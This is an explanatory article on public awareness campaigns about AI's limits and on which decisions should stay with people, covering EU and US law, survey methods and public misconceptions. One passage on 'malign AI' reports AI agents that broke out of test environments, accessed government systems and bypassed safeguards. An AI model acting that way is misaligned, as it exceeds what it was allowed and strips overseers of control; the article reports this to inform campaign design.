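# Public campaigns on the limits of AI and on which decisions should stay with people

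## What these campaigns are and who runs them

Artificial intelligence (AI) is software that learns from data to make predictions or decisions, or to produce text, images and sound. Banks, hospitals, employers and public offices use it, sometimes on people who don't know it is being used. An awareness campaign is an organised effort, over a set period, to change what a large public knows or does about an issue. Several governments, universities and advocacy groups now run such campaigns about AI. Programmes exist in Canada, Finland and the English city of Sheffield, and a bill before the United States Congress would create a national campaign there.

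A campaign on the limits of AI has to answer the factual question of what people can expect AI to do and how often it goes wrong. It also has to answer who should have the authority to make which decisions, including which ones a person or an elected body should keep.

Job training in AI tools often uses the same material as an awareness campaign, but its purpose is to help an employer's staff get work done. A course that teaches caseworkers to use a new assistant teaches nothing to the people whose cases they handle. Product warnings, such as the line under a chatbot's text box about possible mistakes, come from the seller, concern a single product and reach people only once they are using it. Advocacy for a particular law is harder to separate, because a group that wants a ban on facial recognition in the street may also inform many people. That group succeeds when the ban passes, whereas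 an awareness campaign succeeds when people understand the matter better, even if they then oppose the ban. In practice the two overlap, because any discussion of who should decide touches on matters that divide political parties, so an organiser with a preferred answer should at least state it openly.

### One benefit claim, two questions

Suppose a woman loses her job and applies for help with her rent, and the benefits office runs her application through an AI system that estimates the risk of fraud. Suppose also that the office receives 10,000 claims a year, 200 of them fraudulent, and that the system flags 160 of those 200 but also flags one in twenty of the honest claims. It would then flag 490 honest claimants (false positives), who would make up about three in four of all the people it flags.

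Few campaigns will have figures this good on what a system can do, and even these figures don't settle who should decide. Someone has to judge whether catching 160 frauds justifies holding up the rent of 490 honest households. A more cautious setting would spare some of those households but let more fraud through. Choosing between these public aims is a political decision that belongs to people who answer to voters. No accuracy test can determine how much public money should be given up to prevent a missed rent payment.

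An AI system's accuracy doesn't by itself settle whether the system or a person should make a decision. Better software would reduce the number of families left waiting, but even if it never erred, a legislature would still have to settle who qualifies for help, and a refused claimant might reasonably want reasons from a person accountable for the decision. A poor record doesn't settle the question in favour of people either, because caseworkers also make mistakes. If caseworkers wrongly suspected one honest claimant in ten, keeping the machine out would double the number of families left waiting.

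### Four levels of human control

There are more than two ways to divide a decision between a person and a machine. Baumann, Urman and colleagues (2025), in *Reduced AI Acceptance After the Generative AI Boom*, used a scale with four levels when they surveyed representative samples of the Swiss public, 1,514 people in early 2022 and 1,488 in the summer of 2023. (Demand for human control rose between the two surveys, on either side of the launch of ChatGPT.) Applied to the benefit claim, their scale looks like this:

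| Level of human control | In the benefits office |
|---|---|
| A person decides alone | A caseworker reads the application and decides, with no AI output on the screen. |
| A person decides with AI help | The system shows a risk score. The caseworker reads the file and grants or refuses the claim. |
| AI decides and a person may step in | The system pays or suspends the claim. A caseworker can reverse this, on her own initiative or after a complaint. |
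| AI decides alone | The system grants or refuses the claim and nobody in the office examines it. |

The main sign of whether a person or AI makes the decision is what happens when nobody acts. If a person decides with AI help, the claim waits until a caseworker deals with it. If AI decides and a person may step in, a suspended payment stays suspended until somebody notices. Specialists call these arrangements "human-in-the-loop" and "human-on-the-loop", as Baumann and colleagues note, but a campaign for the general public doesn't need either term. Human review, in which a person re-examines an automated decision and has the power to change it, matters most in the second arrangement, where it may be the claimant's only way to reach a human being.

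One office can also work at several levels at once. It might let the system approve simple claims on its own but leave every refusal to a caseworker, because a family may lose its home over a wrong refusal, whereas a wrong approval costs the treasury some money. A claimant can't tell from the phrase "Keep humans in charge" which of these steps it refers to. Baumann and colleagues similarly argue that European rules describe human oversight only in general terms, and that organisations need something more specific. A reserved decision is one that a law or rule requires a person or an elected body to take. The scale records who holds the authority, but not whether the caseworker has the time or knowledge to disagree with the system's score.

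### AI literacy and calibrated trust

AI literacy is the knowledge and skills a person needs to use AI, judge its output and understand its effects on them. The benefit claimant mostly needs the last of these, because she never operates the system that scores her. Legal definitions differ on whether they cover people in her position. The definition in the AI Act, the EU's general law on AI adopted in 2024, covers providers (those who develop AI systems and put them on the market), deployers (those who use them in their work) and "affected persons" (artificialintelligenceact.eu). U.S. Senate bill S.1699, the *Artificial Intelligence Public Awareness and Education Campaign Act* (2025), instead defines "AI consumer literacy" as understanding what different kinds of AI can and cannot do, and being able to use information about AI products and services to make responsible choices about them. This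 definition suits somebody choosing a banking app better than it suits the claimant, who is buying nothing and has no say over whether the office scores her.

The kind of AI a campaign is talking about also matters. Most chatbots run on a large language model, an AI system trained on large amounts of text to produce text. A fraud-scoring system may work quite differently, taking the entries on a form and returning a number. The claimant could ask a chatbot how to fill in the form and, in the same week, send it to an office that scores it. She may have learned from experience that the chatbot sometimes gives a confident wrong answer, but she can infer almost nothing from that about how often the scoring system flags honest people.

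Calibrated trust means trusting a system as much as its record on the task warrants. A claimant may be right to let a chatbot tidy up her covering letter but wrong to rely on it for the filing deadline, which the office publishes on its website. If she misses the deadline because the chatbot gave the wrong date, this is an example of over-reliance, which means accepting an AI system's wrong output when one could have known it was wrong. Turning down good help is also a failure of calibration, and a campaign that only warns people risks encouraging it.

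Raising trust in AI is a different aim from calibrating it, because a campaign that raises trust makes things worse if people already trust a particular system too much. Officials do not always keep the two aims apart. The Office of Senator Mark Kelly's *Kelly, Colleagues Introduce Legislation to Raise Awareness, Boost Public Trust* presented S.1699, which the senator cosponsors, as a way to increase trust in AI, although it also mentions both risks and opportunities.

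Baumann and colleagues treat acceptance as the willingness to accept or object to the use of AI in a given setting, and trust as one factor that may lead to it. Someone can believe that the fraud score is accurate and still object to a machine stopping the rent. A survey or campaign limited to questions about trust will miss that objection.

### From "demystification" to Article 4

An influential early version of the idea came from the Netherlands. In 2021 the Scientific Council for Government Policy (WRR), an independent body that advises the Dutch government, compared AI with electricity and other technologies that had spread through whole societies. It set out five tasks for society:

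- demystification, or getting a realistic picture of what AI is;
- contextualisation, or making it work in a particular setting;
- engagement, or involving the people and groups it affects;
- regulation;
- positioning, or finding the country's place among others in a world that uses AI.

The council put demystification first because it believed that inflated hopes and fears both distract from the opportunities and risks that deserve attention. It attributed the misconceptions partly to staged demonstrations and expressions such as "robot judge". One of its examples was a 2020 newspaper article presented as the unaided work of a language model, although editors had assembled it from eight machine-written essays. Demystification covers what AI can be expected to do, but the question of who should make which decisions falls more naturally under engagement and regulation. A campaign that only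 corrects misconceptions therefore covers about half of the subject.

The European Union then made AI literacy a legal duty, mainly for organisations. The original wording, in the European Union's *Article 4 AI literacy* (2024), required providers and deployers to take measures to ensure, "to their best extent", a sufficient level of AI literacy among their staff and others who operate AI systems on their behalf. The duty applied from February 2025, according to data.europa.eu's *Helping citizens understand AI*. It is essentially job training. AESIA, Spain's AI supervisory agency, explains in its guidance that Article 4 protects affected people indirectly, through better application of the AI Act, and that employers need not measure what their employees know.

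Other parts of the act go further in addressing the public but have less legal force. Holistic AI's *Recital 20* reproduces the passage in the preamble that gives the reasons for AI literacy. These include "democratic control" and helping affected people understand how decisions made with the help of AI will affect them. According to the passage, the European Artificial Intelligence Board, on which the member states sit, will also help the Commission promote public awareness. But a recital explains a law and creates no duty by itself. The operative provision, set out in Better Regulation's *Article 66 Tasks of the Board* (2024), introduces the Board's tasks with the words "may in particular", so the Board is allowed but not obliged to support public awareness.

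In November 2025 the European Commission proposed to remove firms' AI literacy duty. Its *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2025), a package of amendments to the act, described the duty as "unspecified" and proposed that the Commission and the member states foster AI literacy instead. The proposed article said only that they "shall encourage" providers and deployers to train their staff and the others who operate AI for them, which is a narrower task than educating the public. Training obligations for deployers of high-risk systems would have stayed. Parliament wanted to keep an obligation on firms in proportion to their activities, according to Mondaq's *Digital Omnibus on AI*.

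The final text, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, published in the Official Journal on 24 July 2026, is a compromise that keeps a binding duty on providers and deployers but weakens it. They must now take measures "to support the development of AI literacy" among the same groups of people, but need not guarantee any specific level for any individual. According to the recitals, the duty was weakened because a strict obligation did not suit every type of organisation and weighed most on smaller firms. Under the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur's guidance, *AI literacy*, the revised duty still covers organisations of every size and sector, including those whose only AI system is a general-purpose one such as a chatbot.

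Public authorities have three tasks under the new Article 4:

- the Commission and the member states must support and facilitate the efforts of providers and deployers, small and medium-sized enterprises in particular;
- the Commission must publish practical examples of how to comply;
- the Board must adopt recommendations, including common objectives, to help the Commission and the member states promote the literacy that the article requires of firms.

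All three concern people who operate AI for an organisation. Article 4 does not require the Commission or the member states to inform the wider public, though governments may choose to run awareness campaigns. A recital mentions "other affected persons" and suggests that the authorities could draw on a digital skills framework for citizens and an AI literacy framework for schools, but they do not have to. The regulation also left Article 66 unchanged, so raising public awareness remains an optional task for the Board. Article 4 could still help campaigns distribute teaching material, because many employers now have a legal reason to want material that is good and free.

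### The American bill

S.1699 would create a campaign for the general public by law. The idea goes back to a framework that a bipartisan group of senators published in May 2024, and Senators Brian Schatz, a Democrat, and Todd Young, a Republican, introduced a first bill that June, according to Nextgov's *Bill would require Commerce to launch AI public awareness campaign* (2024). A Senate committee approved an amended version, the U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Public Awareness and Education Campaign Act* (2024), and reported it on 18 December 2024, but it went no further before that Congress ended about two weeks later. Young reintroduced the proposal on 8 May 2025.

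Under the 2025 text, the Secretary of Commerce would have 180 days from enactment to start the campaign, which would end five years after enactment. Its materials would have to explain:

- where people meet AI in daily life, including in automated decision-making and fraud detection;
- the capabilities and limitations of consumer products, with questions to put to a provider;
- what rights individuals have in law with respect to AI;
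- how to recognise AI-generated media, with special outreach to older people and others whom fraudsters are likely to target.

The Secretary would publish everything in several languages on a website that works on mobile phones, and spread the core messages through television, radio and online advertising. Private or nonprofit organisations with experience of public service campaigns could help distribute the material. The Secretary would also have to consult universities, community organisations, other levels of government and industry, including AI developers, which have a commercial interest in how the campaign describes their products.

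The bill's evaluation requirements are fairly demanding. They include baseline data, yearly updates of the materials and an annual report to Congress, with indicators for reach, engagement, satisfaction and the adoption of best practices. Only the last indicator measures what people do afterwards, and none would show whether their trust in AI had become better calibrated. The larger weakness is that the bill authorises no additional funds. The Department of Commerce would have to pay for five years of national advertising out of its existing budget, or do much less than the bill describes.

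The benefit claimant could learn from such a campaign that offices use automated decision-making and what rights she has under current law. But the bill does not require any material on which decisions should stay with people, or on how citizens might influence that. This omission may have been needed to win support from both parties. The U.S. Senate record lists three Republicans and three Democrats as supporters, including Young.

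Despite that support, the same record shows no action on the bill since the Senate referred it to its Commerce Committee on the day of introduction. An identical House bill, H.R. 7151, went to committee in January 2026. BillTrack50's *S1699* (2025), a page on a legislation-tracking site, still listed the Senate bill as in committee in June 2026. In late September, News From The States' *‘Dumbfounds us all’* (2026) reported that the only AI measure Congress could plausibly pass before the November elections concerned electricity costs. The bill will lapse, as the 2024 version did, unless both chambers pass it before the present Congress ends on 3 January 2027.

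## What people believe about AI before a campaign starts

The evaluation rules in the American bill call for baseline data, and a campaign without such a law needs them just as much. An organiser who writes the leaflets first will probably spend part of the budget telling readers things they already know. In *Our Mental Models Approach*, Morgan, Fischhoff and colleagues (2001) set the rule that a message should cover what people need to know but don't know yet. In their experience, organisations break this rule very often. Communicators ask technical experts what the public ought to hear, pass the draft around the office for approval, and may blame the audience for missing the point.

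### The mental models method

A mental model is a person's understanding of how something works. People interpret new information through the mental models they already have, so a correct sentence can still leave a wrong impression. Researchers at Carnegie Mellon University developed a method based on this idea in the early 1990s. A campaign using this method records what experts know, interviews a small number of people, surveys a larger number, and then addresses only the gaps between expert and public understanding that affect decisions.

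The list should include only facts that bear on a decision the audience faces, which leaves out most of what experts know. For example, a benefit claimant who is thinking of asking a chatbot for her filing deadline needs to know whether the chatbot checks the office's website before it answers, how often it gets such dates wrong, and what happens to a late claim. In *Mental Models for Scientists Communicating With the Public* (Issues in Science and Technology, 2023), Kara Morgan and Baruch Fischhoff recommend drawing these facts as an influence diagram, with arrows from each factor to the ones it affects.

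Campaigns about chatbots can start from *Six misconceptions about large language models* (Lin, 2026), which describes six common errors and finds something true in each. For example, a model does not keep learning from its conversations, so people who believe that a chatbot remembers nothing about them are partly right. But the product built around the model may store what they type, and the company may use its logs for later training, which matters to someone about to enter their medical history. Lin draws on the technical literature and published policies, so a campaign still has to find out how many people in its audience hold each misconception.

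The choice of experts needs some care. Eileen Yam, who directs science and society research at Pew, an American polling organisation, told 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation with a podcast, that 74% of the AI experts in Pew's polling expect AI to make people more productive, compared with 17% of the public. She added that these experts study AI or work in the industry. Their knowledge of how a system works belongs in the list, but their optimism about it does not. For the benefits office, the panel should include a caseworker.

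The interviews come next. In *Assessing what to address in science communication*, Bruine de Bruin and Bostrom (2013) advise interviewers to start with an open question such as "What have you heard about this?", ask for more until the person has nothing to add, and only then raise particular topics or terms. A more specific opening would teach people the answer. In a study of smart electricity meters, interviewees expected a meter to report on each appliance and suggest savings, whereas the utilities mainly wanted to charge more at peak hours. If the interviewers had explained that purpose first, they would never have heard the misconception. For the same reason, interviewers must not correct anybody until the end, which specialists find particularly hard. The interviews should also be one to one, since members of a focus group tend to keep quiet about beliefs that the others don't share.

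Ten to fifteen interviews are often enough to catch the most common beliefs. If one person in five holds a belief and would mention it when given the chance, there is a 93% chance that at least one of twelve randomly chosen people will raise it. For a belief that one person in fifty holds, the chance is 22%. A sample this small can identify the main beliefs but can't measure how common they are.

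The survey should borrow its wording from the interviews. Bruine de Bruin and Bostrom recommend true-or-false statements, because multiple-choice answers are more likely to give respondents hints. After each statement, respondents state how sure they are, from 50% (a guess) to 100% (certain). A campaign then has to deal with both wrong beliefs that people hold confidently and correct beliefs that they hold too weakly to act on. Before the survey goes out, a few people should read it aloud and say what they think each question means.

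Survey designers disagree about offering a "don't know" option. Bruine de Bruin and Bostrom advise against adding it to knowledge questions, because it lets people withhold beliefs they may well act on. Yam said in the 80,000 Hours interview that Pew often offers "not sure" in its questions on AI, and that about a fifth of respondents choose it on some of them. The option suits opinion questions, such as whether AI will benefit society, because a person may have no opinion. It is less suited to questions about what a claimant believes her deadline to be, because she has to act even if she is unsure.

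The last task is to choose among the gaps. A misconception deserves space if it is common and if the people who hold it behave differently from those who don't. In one study of HIV, a few interviewees had misunderstood how to use condoms. The survey that followed found the same errors even among otherwise knowledgeable people, and those who made them were more likely to have unsafe sex. (A correlation of this kind does not prove that correcting the belief will change the behaviour, which is one reason to test the messages.)

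Sometimes the experts are the ones who lack information. Morgan and Fischhoff describe Kenyan food-safety specialists who couldn't understand why farmers refused a disinfectant dip for poultry. The farmers refused because shoppers were afraid of the chemicals and would not buy the birds. Open-ended questions about AI produce similar surprises. Among Americans who rated its risks to society as high, 9% mentioned jobs, while 27% wrote about the loss of human abilities and connections, the most common worry. Yam's interviewer, who follows AI closely, said he would not have ranked that worry first.

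### The FrameWorks study of 2021

Before ChatGPT arrived, the FrameWorks Institute, an American nonprofit that studies how the public thinks about social issues, applied much the same approach to AI. *Communicating About the Social Implications of AI* (Conklin, L'Hôte and colleagues, 2021) is about predictive algorithms, which use past data to estimate what will happen, as the fraud score does. The team interviewed 11 researchers and advocates, held a feedback session with people in the field, and then spent two hours with each of 25 members of the public, asking about policing, child welfare and health care.

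The interviewees used "AI" for almost any impressive new device, including fitness watches that may not use AI, but rarely thought of search engines or social media feeds as AI. They talked about data being "fed" in and results that the machine "spits out", but had little idea what happened in between. Many thought of prediction as a kind of seeing. They imagined cameras catching child abusers in the act, and one person proposed implanting chips in children at risk. Few worried about surveillance when its purpose was to stop crime or abuse.

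The interviewees also kept returning to whether machines would replace people, and seldom considered how a caseworker and a program might share a task. Those who thought of intelligence as stored information expected that machines would replace people, while those who thought of it as feeling or creativity expected that they would not. They blamed harm from AI on a glitch or a person with bad intentions. Conklin and colleagues regard this as a serious obstacle, because a program can work exactly as designed and still treat a group unfairly, for instance if it learns from arrest records that reflect where the police chose to patrol.

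Twenty-five interviews can't show how common any of these ideas were, and the brief recommends further research before anyone settles on a message. A bigger difficulty for a neutral campaign is that the expert views the public was expected to grasp included proposals to regulate or prohibit some uses of AI. Disagreeing with those proposals is a political difference rather than a gap in knowledge. The study also treats the belief that algorithms are less biased than people as an error, although this depends on the algorithm and the people it replaces. An organiser who uses the findings should keep the factual misunderstandings, such as thinking of prediction as a kind of sight, separate from the policy proposals.

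### What people know and use now

Many Americans now think first of chatbots when they think of AI. In *What do Americans think AI is?*, Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues (2026) asked 5,119 American adults in February 2026 which technology came to mind first. About three in ten named chatbots, 8% named robots or science fiction, and only 3% named search engines. ChatGPT has replaced the fitness watches of 2021 as the familiar example, but the scoring system in the benefits office is still hard for the public to see. A poster about "AI in your benefits office" would probably make many readers think of a chatbot at the front desk.

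Campaigns no longer need to do much to raise awareness of AI. The share of Americans who say they have heard a lot about it rose from 26% in 2022 to 48% in 2026, and 96% have heard at least a little. But awareness varies by age and education. *How Americans View AI and Its Impact on People and Society* (Kennedy, Yam and colleagues, 2025) reports that, in a June 2025 survey of 5,023 adults, 62% of those under 30 had heard a lot, compared with 32% of those aged 65 and over. The share was 60% among postgraduates and 38% among people who had not gone beyond high school.

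Figures on AI use vary with the question asked. Gottfried and colleagues at Pew found that 51% of adults do not use chatbots. Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge* reports that 72% of 5,154 adults surveyed in July 2026 had used at least one major AI tool. The Rutgers question includes people who tried a tool once, and its respondents came from an online panel that people choose to join, whereas Pew samples addresses at random. Pew's figure is the safer guide to how many people never use a chatbot. Nearly all of these surveys are American, so a campaign in Finland or Sheffield would have to collect its own data.

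### Trusting too much

The best evidence on how people think a chatbot works is a poll of 2,301 American adults by the Searchlight Institute and Tavern Research in August 2025. *How do people think AI works?* (2026), a blog post, reanalysed the data. While 86% knew that chatbots write text and answer questions, only 28% said that a chatbot guesses which words should come next from patterns it has learned. The most common view, held by 45%, was that it looks up the exact answer in a database. Another 21% thought it follows a script of prewritten responses, and 6% thought a human types the replies behind the scenes. Regular users did no better than everyone else.

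The lookup theory, the belief that a chatbot retrieves its answers from a database, resembles the idea of intelligence as stored information that Conklin and colleagues heard in 2021. It could do harm, because people have little reason to check a fact that they think came from a reference work. According to Pew Research Center (2026), about four in ten American adults use chatbots to search for information, which is among the most common uses. F-Secure (2026), which sells security software and so has an interest in the result, surveyed 1,500 chatbot users in the United States and Britain and found that 35.5% rarely or never check answers that sound confident. None of these polls shows that the people who hold the lookup theory are the ones who don't check. A campaign could test that by asking the same respondents about both.

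The poll's answer key is also slightly out of date. Lin distinguishes between a model, which predicts the next piece of text, and the finished product, which may search outside sources before it replies. Someone who has seen a chatbot list the web pages it consulted has reason to say that it looks things up, though she is wrong if she thinks the answer must match those pages. A campaign that insists chatbots only ever guess words would replace one false belief with another.

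People can also be uneasy about AI without acting on it. AP-NORC's *State of the Facts 2026* (2026), a poll of 1,036 adults in July and August 2026, found that only 20% thought it easy to verify whether information from AI is accurate. Telling the other 80% that chatbots make mistakes may add little. A quick way to check a deadline or a dosage would probably help them more.

### Expecting too little

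Low estimates of what AI can do get less attention, perhaps because campaigners worry more about gullible users. Lin collects examples from publishers of scientific journals, who should be well informed. As of April 2026, SAGE and the Association for Psychological Science told authors in their guidance that language models cannot replicate human creative and critical thinking. Both also warned that some models lack information from after a certain year. That described the first ChatGPT well, but a product that searches the web can find this morning's news. Lin advises dropping the all-or-nothing claims and asking which tasks a particular system does reliably.

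The American public is split almost evenly on AI's general ability. In a 2026 YouGov poll, 33% of Americans said AI thinks better than the average person, 29% said worse and 25% said about the same. They also rated it roughly level with the average computer programmer and the average college professor. Chatbot users tend to be more impressed. *Close encounters of the AI kind* (Rainie, 2025) reports a March 2025 survey in which 49% of them considered the models smarter than themselves.

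AI's measured ability is well above the lower estimates. Stanford University's annual AI Index, as reported by The Decoder (2026), found that models now beat human baselines on PhD-level science questions and competition mathematics. On a standard test of repairing software, their score rose from 60% to nearly 100% in a year. Someone who last tried a chatbot in 2023 and found it hopeless at arithmetic may remember it accurately, but chatbots have changed since then. Test scores are only a rough check on the estimates, because "thinking" covers more than examinations do. The index also describes a "jagged frontier", in which systems that excel at hard tasks still fail at some easy ones.

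By contrast, *The efficiency-gain illusion* (2026), an experiment that made a more direct comparison, found that people overestimate how much AI helps them with simple everyday tasks. The same person may therefore expect too much of AI when looking for a synonym and too little with a difficult statistics problem. This is a reason to ask about particular tasks, because a single question about whether respondents trust AI would average the two errors and might make their expectations look accurate.

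### Why self-rated knowledge misleads

People's own assessments of how well they understand AI are a poor guide to what they know. In the Rutgers survey, 59% of Americans said they understood the basics of how AI works, but when asked to mark 12 statements as accurate or inaccurate, they scored 48% on average. Among people who use AI every day, 82% said they understood the basics, and the average score was 49%. Random guessing would score about 50% on such a test, although if respondents could also decline to answer, the results are somewhat better than that comparison suggests. Daily use seems to make people more confident but adds almost no knowledge, at least of the kind these statements covered.

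The Future of Life Institute (2025), a campaign group that wants strict rules for advanced AI, reported a similar pattern in its poll of 2,000 Americans. Self-described experts and frequent AI users held views close to those of people who scored low on its knowledge test. High scorers were more sceptical of AI and more in favour of regulation. That last result supports the group's position, so the gap between claimed expertise and test scores is more useful evidence, particularly as Rutgers found it independently.

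People also misjudge their own behaviour. In *The efficiency-gain illusion*, almost nobody said they would use AI to find another word for "enjoy", yet 54% of participants did so when given the task. More than 21% used it to work out which day comes two days after Monday. A survey that asks people whether they check a chatbot's answers is likely to be similarly unreliable, so where possible a campaign should watch a small group do the task.

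Kennedy and colleagues found that 53% of Americans had little or no confidence that they could tell AI-made pictures, videos and text from human work. They may be right, because the task is hard, but only a test with real and generated examples would show whether they are.

A knowledge test can also fail if it tests vocabulary. In April 2026 YouGov found that 34% of Americans, and 41% of daily users, could identify what "LLM" stands for, but nobody needs to know the abbreviation to decide whether to believe a chatbot. In the Searchlight poll, only 51% knew what "hallucination" means when applied to AI. The blog post concluded that the other half did not know AI makes things up, but some of them may have known this without knowing the word. Yam avoids even the phrase "AI recognises patterns in data", because a retired relative might ask what data are.

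Better questions use plain words and concern something that the respondent might have to decide. For the benefit claimant and her neighbours, a survey could include these statements:

| True or false? | Answer | Decision it affects |
|---|---|---|
| Every answer from a chatbot comes out of a database of facts that somebody has checked. | False | Whether to look up a deadline on the office's own website |
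| A system that catches four in five fraudsters can still flag more honest people than fraudsters. | True | Whether to assume that a person the system flags has cheated |
| The best AI systems now score higher than human experts on some tests of advanced science. | True | Whether to rule out AI for a difficult task |

The statement about fraudsters is true of the benefits office in the earlier example. Respondents should rate their confidence in each answer. Suppose a respondent gets six out of ten statements right and says she was 85% sure on average. Her confidence exceeds her accuracy by 25 percentage points, and she will probably not look for the information she lacks. Someone who also gets six right but is 60% sure on average has the same gaps in her knowledge but is more aware of them.

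Respondents should see the correct answers before they leave, because Bruine de Bruin and Bostrom warn that people who see a false statement repeatedly may later remember it as true. The organiser should also recheck the answers before each new round, because an outdated answer key would mark the best-informed respondents wrong. The statement about advanced science, for example, would have been false a few years ago.

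## What to tell people about what AI can and cannot do

The survey statement about advanced science depends on the year in which somebody reads it, whereas the one about fraudsters and honest claimants would have been true in any year, because it follows from arithmetic. A campaign needs to know in advance which of its messages will go out of date. Statements about the limits of AI fall into four kinds, which last for very different lengths of time:

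- tasks that AI cannot do yet, where a statement may hold for only a few months;
- uneven reliability, where a system can do a task but sometimes fails at it, which tends to persist for years while the failure rates change;
- outcomes that nobody can predict well from the available data, where a statement holds at least until somebody collects better data;
- things that ability does not confer, such as authority or responsibility, where a statement holds until the law changes.

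People can read the same sentence in several of these ways. If a poster says that AI can't decide who deserves help with the rent, some readers will think the software isn't clever enough, and others will think it has no right to decide. Those who think it isn't clever enough will stop believing the poster when better software comes out.

### What AI can do now

In November 2026 an AI-assisted proof settled the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers that had been open since 1859. *Humanity’s First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) cites a version of the broader, generalised hypothesis in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step of a proof. It also cites AI-assisted progress on the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations for fluid flow, and a gold-medal performance at the world finals of a university programming contest.

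AI can also complete long practical tasks. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, measures the length of software tasks that a model completes half the time, based on how many hours a skilled person would need. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026) puts the best public models at up to 27 hours, or more than three working days, on a new set of harder tasks with checkable answers. The figure was about an hour in March 2025. Models still fail about half of the tasks of that length, so the result doesn't mean that a firm can hand over three days of work without checking it.

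METR found that the length of tasks AI can complete doubles about every 3.6 months. If that continued, a leaflet that put the limit at one day's work would understate it roughly tenfold after a year.

Claims that AI cannot do something are also fragile because a single success refutes them. (A claim that AI has done something stays true, although it may soon understate what AI can do.) Each "cannot" claim should therefore state the kind of system it covers, the month it was last checked and the date of the next check. At the current pace of progress, checking every three or four months is about right. Posters and printed leaflets can't be updated that often, so they should carry only statements that will stay true. The rest belong on a web page that somebody is assigned to update.

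That person will need recent test results. In December 2025, the AI Security Institute, a British government body that tests advanced AI, brought together two years of results in its *Frontier AI Trends Report*. The report is a good introduction, but newer models have overtaken the ones it describes.

### The Dutch list of myths, five years on

The Dutch council that put demystification first also published a list of eight beliefs about technology that it regarded as myths, five of them about AI itself. The list was well informed and avoided wild claims in either direction, so it is a fair test of how long such material lasts.

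| Belief that the council called a myth in 2021 | The council's correction in late 2026 |
|---|---|
| AI is neutral | Still sound |
| AI is more rational than the human mind | Sound on misuse, out of date on ability |
| AI is a black box | Misleading about large language models |
| AI will soon equal humans | Badly out of date |
| Malign AI could turn against humans | Partly out of date |

The correction about neutrality has lasted best. The council explained that prejudice can enter a system through its training data or the goal its designers choose, but accepted that a system can still be more neutral than people. It also pointed out that definitions of fairness can conflict mathematically, a problem that a better model can't fix. The fraud-scoring system in the benefits office is an example. About one in four of its flags was right when 2% of claims were fraudulent. In another district,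 where 10% are fraudulent, the same system would produce 800 correct flags and 450 false ones from 10,000 claims, so nearly two in three would be right. Honest claims are equally likely to be flagged in both districts, so the system is fair by that measure, even though a flag is much more likely to be right in the second district.

On rationality, the council warned against mistaking correlation for cause and against software said to read emotions from faces, and both warnings still apply. It also compared a chess computer with a horse, which outruns people without surpassing them at anything else. That comparison suited the systems of 2021, most of which did one thing, but not a single model that does advanced mathematics, programming and science.

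The council's most outdated correction is its response to the belief that AI would soon equal humans. It wrote that all existing AI was "narrow" and that matching human intelligence remained far out of reach without further fundamental breakthroughs. It also advised taking the goal seriously and criticised experts who brushed such concerns aside. People still disagree about whether any system matches human intelligence in general, partly because they mean different things by it, but campaigns today should not tell the public that the prospect is distant.

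Its treatment of the "black box" is still useful for some systems. The council separated things that only specialists understand, things that a company keeps secret, calculations too numerous to trace and reasoning that people may be unable to follow. If the benefit claimant can't find out how her fraud score works because the supplier treats it as a trade secret, a legislature could change that. But even specialists can't fully explain the most advanced models. *Behind the Curtain* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) reports that leading AI figures admit they can't fully control their systems because they don't fully understand them. Telling the public that the black box is a myth would contradict the people who build the models.

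On malign AI, the council argued that machines have no lust for power and that the greater danger is a system pursuing a badly chosen goal too effectively. That distinction is still a good one, but the council also played down the whole scenario, arguing that it required a kind of AI that was nowhere in sight. *Guardrails for growth* (2026), a report by the British House of Commons' Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, describes agents (AI systems that carry out tasks by themselves) that broke out of test environments, accessed government systems and bypassed safeguards. Because none of this requires malice, a campaign can truthfully say that AI has no evil intentions and still mislead readers about the risk.

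The remaining three beliefs are about technology in general: that governments should regulate it as little as possible, that there is no alternative to its present form, and that it can solve all of society's problems. The belief about regulation is a political opinion, so a public body running a neutral campaign should not list it as a myth.

The council's corrections about data, goals and human choices lasted, but those that relied on how capable AI was at the time did not. An organiser who wants to reuse "AI myths" from an earlier campaign could first sort them in the same way.

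### Failing at easy things

AI often fails at tasks that it has already shown it can do. Kelly and colleagues at Google designed Humanity's First Exam to measure how often this happens. They began with social media posts about silly mistakes by AI, then wrote new questions that people could answer without special knowledge. One question shows coffee mugs and asks how many at the front have no steam rising from them. Another shows a neon sign and asks for the colour of the third letter of each word. Faisal (2026) explains in *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions* that the 544 questions form 136 families of four, each with an original question and three variants that change the wording, objects or layout.

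The best five of the 18 models answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly on a single try. Kelly and colleagues then counted a family of question variants as solved only if the model was right consistently, across both repeated tries and variants. By that standard the same five models averaged 86%, and the best of them, GPT-6.2 Astra, reached 92.4%. These models could solve something in every family at least once, so their failures did not come from a lack of ability. Some other models did far worse. In the weakest case, the share of families the model solved at least once was 80 percentage points higher than the share it solved consistently. People who use a fast, cheap model may therefore have a very different experience from those who use the best one.

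Kelly and colleagues kept a starting question only if at least one of five models from earlier in 2026 got it wrong at least once in four tries. The exam therefore consists of questions likely to cause trouble, and these figures don't measure how often AI makes mistakes in everyday use. Errors in visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, and giving the models more time to reason helped much less with these than with text. A chatbot is probably more likely to give the benefit claimant the wrong deadline if she photographs the letter from the office than if she types out what it says.

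The exam also doesn't show that people are more reliable than AI. Most people can answer the questions, but they don't all get them right every time. Tired caseworkers misread dates too. A fair comparison would require giving people the same questions repeatedly and scoring them by the same rule.

Small error rates add up. If each answer has a 97% chance of being right and the answers are independent, the chance that ten in a row are all right is

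0.97¹⁰ ≈ 0.74,

or about 74%. There is roughly one chance in four of at least one mistake. After 23 answers, the chance that all of them are right falls below one half. An office that relied on 10,000 such answers a year would expect about 300 wrong ones, even if each member of staff rarely saw one.

The calculation assumes that mistakes are independent. If a system's mistakes cluster in one area, such as reading photographs, someone who never uses it for that will see fewer mistakes than the calculation suggests, and someone who uses it for that every day will see more. If a check catches nine errors in ten, the share of correct answers rises from 97% to 99.7%, and the chance that all ten are right rises to about 97%. A campaign can use the calculation to explain why people should check important answers, without suggesting that most answers are wrong.

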